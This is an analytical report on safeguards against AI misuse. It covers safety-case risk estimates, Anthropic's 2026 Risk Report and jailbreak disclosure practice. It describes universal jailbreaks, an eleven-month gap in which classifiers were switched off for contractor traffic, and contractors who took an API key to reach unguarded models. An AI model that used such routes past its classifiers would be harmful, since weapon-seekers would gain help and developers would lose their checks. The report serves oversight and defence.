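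The reply fails for fast attacks, such as GTG-50014's three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough to such threats, and they leave the problem open. Their method therefore suits a long biological weapons project much better than most cybercrime. It doesn't suit open-weight models at all, because the developer can't recall them.

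A month should be plenty of time for a company to act on a hosted model if it wants to, since Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. It is much less certain that a company would shut down a model because of its own estimate, since the estimate has so many debatable inputs and the company would lose customers.

The safety case also depends on the developer keeping its safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Even thorough red-teaming of the public version of Claude would not have revealed it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on the safeguards for each major way they offer a model, which would make such gaps easier to find.

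### Official guidance and industry practice

Clymer and colleagues built their example on guidance that AISI published in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. These include system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep attackers out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective.
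3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

A developer could follow all five steps without calculating a risk figure. This makes the guidance easier to use but leaves the developer to decide what counts as sufficient. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to address this, by linking a measurement of the safeguards to a threshold for release. It adds that developers could instead show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or help society become more resilient to attacks.

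The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 account of industry practice is closer to AISI's five steps than to the full calculation. Developers test safeguards individually to find specific weaknesses, and in combination to see how the whole system performs. The Forum says that only some developers and outside researchers have "begun exploring" structured ways to turn these results into estimates of residual risk. The approach it describes, which resembles Clymer and colleagues' model, combines the effort needed to get past the safeguards with expert estimates of who the attackers are and how long they would persist, then tests which inputs affect the answer most.

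GovAI finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. Current evaluations focus mostly on safeguards around the model itself and don't cover the whole system, which also includes access controls and monitoring after release. A developer that used such an evaluation in the uplift model might underestimate the effort attackers need, because bans and identity checks also slow them down.

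### No published estimate from a developer

As of early December 2026, no leading developer is known to have published a numerical estimate of the harm it expects from misuse after safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives its overall ratings in words such as "low". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment. An earlier post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence about their biological safeguards, but not a complete safety case.

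The published numbers mostly describe how often safeguards fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing on a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 70 attempts on average to succeed. This figure could help a developer estimate E(r), but it doesn't show how many people would make 70 attempts, how many the developer would ban first, or what the rest could do with the answers.

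Developers have some good reasons not to give a precise figure for risk. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. A precise figure can also give readers false confidence. A company that wanted to release a model could probably find an expert who believed that attackers give up after three months rather than six, and in the example above that change would be enough for the model to pass.

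That argues more for publishing the inputs than for publishing nothing. A company that rates its risk as "low" has also made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they persist, but outsiders can't see those assumptions. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree. A developer could publish its threshold before testing, then its red team's results and a range for each of the other inputs. If the model passed only at the favourable end of a range, readers would know which assumption to question.

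## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's risk reports give some of the assumptions behind the company's ratings, but not enough for a reader to recalculate the ratings. The second report, published on 14 August 2026 and 186 pages long, rates the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "low". In it, Anthropic also discloses that for eleven months its biological classifiers had not run on conversations with its contractors, so the first report, in February, had rated that risk too favourably.

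### What the report covers

Each of Anthropic's system cards describes a model at its release. The risk reports cover all the company's models together, including those that only its staff use, and assess safeguards as well as abilities. In February Anthropic said it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August report covers events up to 15 July.

| Risk | February rating | August rating |
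|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models ("sabotage" in the February report) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Anthropic assesses both the marginal and the absolute level of each risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and safeguards like Anthropic's. Residual risk is narrower, counting only the harm people do with one company's models. Unlike marginal risk, absolute risk doesn't shrink when rivals release equally dangerous models. But if those rivals have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, the real danger is greater than the absolute rating implies.

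Anthropic also withheld an appendix from the February report and an incident that bears on alignment from the August report. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it review the misalignment section. According to The Next Web, the review ranked the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but still left the incident out. With any redaction, readers can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed their view of the rating.

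### Who might build a weapon

For known weapons, Anthropic worries about individuals or small groups with limited resources, who might use a model to make up for missing skills. It assumes that well-resourced groups can already build such weapons, so AI would not help them much. Zvi objects that making a weapon much easier to build still matters, even for a group that could have built it without AI. That seems right, since a group that would not start a five-year project might start one that takes a year.

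Anthropic worries that expert-backed teams could create a novel weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. It divides the danger into three steps and gives a rough probability for each. The first three rows below show the ranges that Zvi reports, and the last two show the products of those ranges.

| Step | Low end | High end |
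|---|---:|---:|
| A particular threat actor tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three steps, for one threat actor | 0.0005% | 0.2% |
| All three steps, for ten threat actors | 0.005% | 2% |

According to Zvi, Anthropic cites estimates from as high as 1 in 50 per decade to as low as 1 in 20,000. The three ranges give exactly these totals for ten threat actors, so Anthropic presumably assumed about ten.

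Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. At the high end, the chance is about 0.2% a year, which would make the expected damage at least twice that of the COVID-19 example. At the low end, the expected damage would be 400 times smaller. These figures describe the general threat before Anthropic considers Claude's abilities and safeguards, so they don't show how much of the danger Claude adds.

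Zvi thinks the high end is too low. He points out that Anthropic thinks the first step is likely already happening, and that accidental releases have happened before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Some of these states may have no interest in anything worse than COVID-19. But if three of the ten actors were certain to try, and the other figures stayed at their high end, the total would rise from 2% to about 7% per decade.

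### How Anthropic reaches "low"

In February Anthropic judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel weapons. By June it was much less confident about its newest model, Mythos 5. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The rating for novel weapons still stayed at low, so it must now depend more on safeguards or on the belief that few people will try.

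Anthropic also changed its threshold for saying that a model has dangerous abilities in this category, from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give the relevant actors significant uplift but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Zvi thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. Anthropic did put strict biology classifiers on Fable 5, so the new wording did not leave that model unprotected. But the company made the threshold harder to cross just as its models were approaching it, which weakens trust in it.

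For known weapons, Anthropic already treats its best models as dangerous without safeguards. Its argument for a low rating is roughly that a small group with few skills would need a model's help over a long period, and therefore a jailbreak that works on many requests and keeps working. Anthropic says classifiers make such universal jailbreaks hard to find. It also searches for any that become widely available and fixes those it finds, so it argues that few groups should get enough help to succeed.

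Zvi agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single answer, but he doubts that single answers are safe. A group that lacks only one piece of knowledge might need only a narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, other red-teaming, its threat intelligence team and searches of public sources. According to Zvi, UK AISI is much better at finding new ones than the rest of these efforts, so Anthropic's own searches miss jailbreaks that a skilled team can find. AISI presumably misses some too. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it aims to build an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. The searches are better evidence about jailbreaks that people post online, which novices are most likely to use.

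Some of Anthropic's models also have fewer safeguards than others. In February the stronger set, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), included classifiers, manual vetting of users exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model weights. The lighter set, ASL-2, relied mainly on safety training and channels for reporting weaknesses. Sonnet 4 was the most capable model with only the lighter set. The scientist working on bird flu later turned out to have used it, so experts as well as novices use the less protected models.

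### Eleven months without classifiers

The low rating also depends on the assumption that the classifiers are running. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

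The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review, so a single mistake disabled two layers that should have been separate.

Access controls were also weak. Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat model, and that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one such vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

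After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual use.

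Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The conclusion is plausible, but the check could have missed a malicious contractor who had taken a red-teaming job. Dangerous requests would have looked like part of the work, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to about one in ten. Reading the other 348 would have taken little effort, although even a careful reader might struggle to tell a real attacker from a good red-teamer. The point about short conversations also assumes that an attacker needs a lot of help, which Zvi questions.

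In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and, after reviewing the logs, considered the risk low.

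### Why the rating rose without evidence of misuse

Anthropic now says its models posed a low risk in February, rather than the very low risk stated in its first report. It had found no harm, but the correction is reasonable because a risk rating covers what could happen as well as what did. In February, a low-skilled attacker could have reached the models by a route that Anthropic had overlooked. The company acknowledges that its first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

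Anthropic concludes that the discovery also means "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Zvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If somebody told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without any classifiers, rather than a jailbreak.

Even a small gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of the classifiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers send 10,000 dangerous requests, and that the classifiers cover 99% of them and stop 99% of those they cover. Of the 9,900 covered requests, 99 get past the classifiers. The 100 uncovered requests also get through. If the developer improved its classifiers so that they missed a tenth as many requests, about ten would get past them, but 100 would still go through the gap. Real attackers could do more damage, because anyone who found the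 gap would send every request through it.

A developer whose risk rating relies on safeguards should therefore state what share of traffic they cover and how it knows. Without that evidence, a rating of "low" assumes that the safeguards are switched on everywhere. Each day, the developer could send harmless test messages that should trigger its classifiers through every route into its models, and publish the share blocked. If Anthropic had included the contractors' platforms in such a test, it would probably have found the gap within a day.

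Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### What the report leaves out

Cyber misuse is not among the report's core threats, although spies and criminals have repeatedly used Claude for it. In February Anthropic said it concentrates on a few of the most severe dangers, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage policy and further safety work. Zvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but he thinks that in practice a risk report has to address them. He has a good case, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5's hacking ability dangerous enough to keep from the general public, yet its risk report does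 not rate what attackers could still do with it after safeguards.

The ratings also have no numbers. Zvi notes that nothing strictly separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he would be inclined to rate the misalignment risk medium. People at Anthropic had trouble with the terms too, and the review by Mythos 5 disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic could define its terms without pretending to be precise. For example, it could define "low" as less than a stated yearly chance of a stated amount of damage, and then argue about which side of that line a risk falls on.

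The report's coverage stops on 15 July, a month before publication, though it includes at least one training mistake that Anthropic discovered after that date. Some delay is unavoidable in a document this long. But Anthropic published its five cases of worrying biological research four weeks after the report, so the report's first readers could not consider them when judging the rating.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report. Zvi writes that in the trust's place he would, at a minimum, request one next time.

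### What an outside reviewer found in February

The August report lacked the kind of outside review that part of the February report received. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models, partly on the basis of a survey about how people used the model.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR thought the framing of its questions needed changing. METR had also found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

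METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Readers therefore learned from the review that the rating was probably right but the published argument for it was weak, which they could not easily have learned from Anthropic. This is useful to know before the next model, when the same argument might be used to support a wrong rating. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

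METR could check so much because Anthropic shared non-public material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A similar review of the weapons section might still have missed the contractor gap. Reviewers depend heavily on what a company shows them, and Anthropic had not thought of its human feedback platforms as a risk. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every way to access the models and proof that the classifiers ran on each. Now that the failure is public, a good reviewer might ask for both.

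### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind report the remaining risk

OpenAI reports each model's test results in a system card and decides whether to release the model by comparing it with a threshold. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI releases a High-capability model, outsiders can infer that it considered the remaining risk small enough, but the framework doesn't require it to state how much risk remains.

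This approach covers cybersecurity, which is missing from Anthropic's core threats. In September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The company was already rewriting its safety rules by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

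In November OpenAI described its safeguards from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI investigates any breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. A failure like Anthropic's contractor gap would seem to fall under this policy, although OpenAI has wide discretion to decide that disclosure isn't appropriate.

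OpenAI has also arranged for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. If these assessors can check which traffic the safeguards actually cover, they may be better able to find a gap than someone who reviews a finished report.

Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". The 2025 versions of both companies' frameworks focus on whether a particular model is safe enough to develop or release. Neither calls for a regular public rating of the combined risk from all the company's models, which Anthropic attempts in its risk reports.

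## How outsiders can report a jailbreak

An outsider told Anthropic in April 2026 that contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use. Developers also need outsiders to tell them about jailbreaks, because their own testers can't try everything that millions of users will. Yet people who find a dangerous jailbreak often have no good way to report it, according to an August 2026 essay by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS Research, and FAR.AI's Gleave. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from the changes they propose.

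### An unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of dangerous answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

The email went to the address that xAI lists for jailbreak reports in its published security contacts, and on its *Trust & Safety* page the company promises to "take every report seriously". xAI may have fixed the weakness without replying, but researchers who hear nothing can't tell whether the danger is over or whether they should warn anyone else. Nine months later FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, so any lessons the company drew from the report were not enough to protect that model.

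### Which reports developers accept

The table shows the main channels for reporting jailbreaks in mid-2026. Two require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

| Channel | Who can use it | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | NDA that still applies after a fix |
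| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Feedback buttons in Google's products | Any user | None | No signed agreement |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None | No signed agreement |

Both biology bounties are for universal jailbreaks. To win the full reward in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher needed a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the contest ongoing and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also runs all year. It gives accepted researchers free access to Anthropic's latest model, with the classifiers running, and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

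These programmes leave large gaps. Both test for biological threats, so neither clearly covers chemical weapons, the subject of Barton-Cooper's report to xAI. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate public bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. For language models, Meta is interested in privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded similar limits at Google and Meta a year earlier. A researcher can instead report problems with any company's models to 0DIN, but its *Program Scope* lists rewards of only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails.

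Reporting a software flaw can earn far more than reporting a jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OpenAI's new rewards for finding flaws in its software. Only exceptional discoveries earn the maximum, and the usual limit for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000 before bonuses. OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal biological jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, but it offers no standing reward for an equally serious cyber jailbreak.

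Researchers can also face legal risk when a company's security programme excludes jailbreaks. Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not protect people who look for jailbreaks if the programme doesn't cover them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers. They wrote on behalf of 34 specialists in fields including machine learning, law and security.

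### How long should a jailbreak stay secret?

Anyone who learns of a jailbreak before the developer fixes it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, so publishing a working method on social media could be very dangerous.

Jailbreaks also need to stay secret longer than most software flaws, because one that a company has blocked may still work after small changes or on another company's model. Blocking a jailbreak also can't take back any weapon instructions that people have already obtained with it.

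But the NDAs do much more than keep dangerous details secret until a fix is ready. Anthropic bars participants in its biology bounty from disclosing any jailbreak without its consent, "even resolved ones". They may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part in it, while Anthropic may publish what they submit. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

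A researcher who reports a Claude jailbreak under Anthropic's NDA apparently can't tell OpenAI or Google about it without Anthropic's permission. If the jailbreak also works on ChatGPT and Gemini, those models stay exposed unless Anthropic warns their developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

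Anthropic takes a different approach to flaws in its own computer systems. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to report it to each of them. It also lets people who report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had just forced it to take Fable 5 offline. Biological information is more dangerous to publish, which might explain some of the difference, but not why a researcher shouldn't privately warn OpenAI.

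Keeping every report secret also hurts governments and the public, because they can't learn how often safeguards fail or how long developers take to fix them. They need this information to check a company's claim that its residual risk is low.

Strict NDAs may reduce the number of reports. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anybody would sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it. On the forum Hacker News, many commenters criticised the GPT-5.5 contest, and one who worked in the field was reluctant to sign. These comments don't show how many good testers stay away, but those who do may post their jailbreaks online. Anthropic has warned that some people could sell theirs on the black market if they have no well-paid legitimate alternative.

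### Reasons to ignore or play down a report

Developers may also worry about being sued. A victim suing for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company ignored a written warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer might therefore prefer not to invite reports or acknowledge the ones it gets.

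Some evidence suggests that developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm linked to leading AI models, but later backed away after a public backlash. However, nobody has shown that xAI, or any other developer, ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons. Ignoring reports may not help much in court. Barton-Cooper's email and the automated reply are already a record that the warning arrived, and a company that never read it could look worse than one that tried to fix the problem.

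When developers respond to a report, they grade it themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion" to decide whether an answer reveals enough harmful information. Like other developers, it has an interest in giving a low grade, and here a low grade also saves it money. If Anthropic rejects a submission, the NDA can stop the researcher from asking another expert whether the rejection was fair.

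A very detailed public rubric for biology could help somebody plan a weapon, because it would list the facts that earn the most points. A developer could avoid this by publishing only its general criteria and letting an independent specialist see the full rubric and hear appeals.

### Google's objection

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google wants to hear about jailbreaks but doesn't pay for them. Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to report them through the feedback options in its products instead.

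Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 partly supports this claim, but UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had dealt with earlier ones. Developers can often block a particular jailbreak quickly but take much longer to fix the general weakness.

Even if Google is right about the long-term work, its researchers need to know which jailbreaks work, and its feedback options are a poor way to tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting illegal content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked.

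Google's staff can also have trouble checking reports, because the same prompt can produce different answers. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, they may not know whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred tries. Google could require a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does for attacks that hijack another user's AI agent, which must work at least half of the time. An attack that reliable has at most about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so staff could usually confirm it within minutes.

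Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of its products that other tools already made possible. This sensibly filters out trivial reports, but it doesn't justify excluding a jailbreak that provides new help with a weapon.

OpenAI once took much the same position as Google. In earlier rules for its software bounty, it told researchers that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It still excludes most jailbreaks from its public programmes, but it now pays for universal ones in biology. Google could at least pay for the most dangerous kinds of jailbreak too.

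### A standard for reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every leading developer to make four changes:

1. Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.
2. Publish a rubric clear enough for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak is severe. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals, and the company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert. The company would publish how often this happened.
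3. Accept reports all year, for cyber as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.
4. Regularly share jailbreaks and ways to block them with other developers, and publish how much they share.

The first change, letting a researcher privately warn another developer, seems the easiest and most valuable. It takes almost no work from the first developer and could protect millions of users. Year-round channels take more work because somebody has to read many weak reports to find the serious ones.

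In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. A researcher would send it a single report. Its staff would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak and notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish a suitable account and receive a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long developers took to fix them.

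The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It works with all the affected companies and publishes an advisory once a fix is available, so no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

Jailbreaks would need somewhat different disclosure rules from software flaws. When CERT/CC publishes a software flaw, users can protect themselves by installing an update. The public can't install anything to protect itself from a stranger who jailbreaks a model, so publishing the method helps mainly by putting pressure on the developer. If a developer missed its deadline, the clearinghouse could apply much of the same pressure by announcing that a severe jailbreak remained unfixed, without publishing the method.

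A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals, since it would hold working jailbreaks for many models. Because developers would pay the bounties, the clearinghouse would need rules to stop them from influencing the grades. These are real difficulties, but developers already have to protect such secrets, and they have a much stronger interest in low grades than a clearinghouse would.

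*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending the methods used for security flaws to other flaws in AI systems. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government coordinator to receive reports of dangerous abilities in AI models and pass them to agencies that could prepare defences. This would help even when nobody can fix the model, as with open weights, because the agencies could still protect likely targets.

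The US government has since created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for software vulnerabilities rather than jailbreaks. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), these include vulnerabilities that advanced AI models discover.

### FLARE-AI, a first attempt

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026, is an early step towards a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues designed it after surveying 12 reporting systems and holding discussions with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in the forms.

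A person using FLARE-AI first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the tool asks only relevant questions, six of them compulsory, and produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should know about the flaw, and the person chooses which to notify. FLARE-AI does not store the report centrally, which makes it a less attractive target than a full clearinghouse.

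One of its connections is to CERT/CC's reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if they think it necessary, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw an identification number and publish a note about it, as they do for flaws in ordinary software.

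When FLARE-AI launched, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. It does not grade jailbreaks, pay researchers or set deadlines for fixes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that people could abuse a system that distributes flaws widely. Each extra recipient of a working jailbreak could also leak it.

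FLARE-AI could not have made xAI answer Barton-Cooper, and xAI was not among the developers that Longpre and colleagues consulted. But if CERT/CC had received the same report, its specialists could have contacted xAI themselves and warned other developers whose models had the same weakness.

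## What the law makes developers report

The law now requires the largest developers to report on their own models, though developers can mostly decide for themselves how to treat an outsider's jailbreak report. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). None of these laws requires a developer to publish a figure for the misuse risk that remains after safeguards.

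### Who must report, and to whom

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions for models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and much of it matches California's law word for word.

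The EU's rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act.

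| | California | New York | EU, for companies that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For regulators only | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
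| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | From public summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Misuse risk after safeguards | Summary of results, in no set format | Same | Estimate for the regulator, in words or numbers |

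Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police. A company that has not signed the EU's Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to Recital 115 of the EU AI Act.

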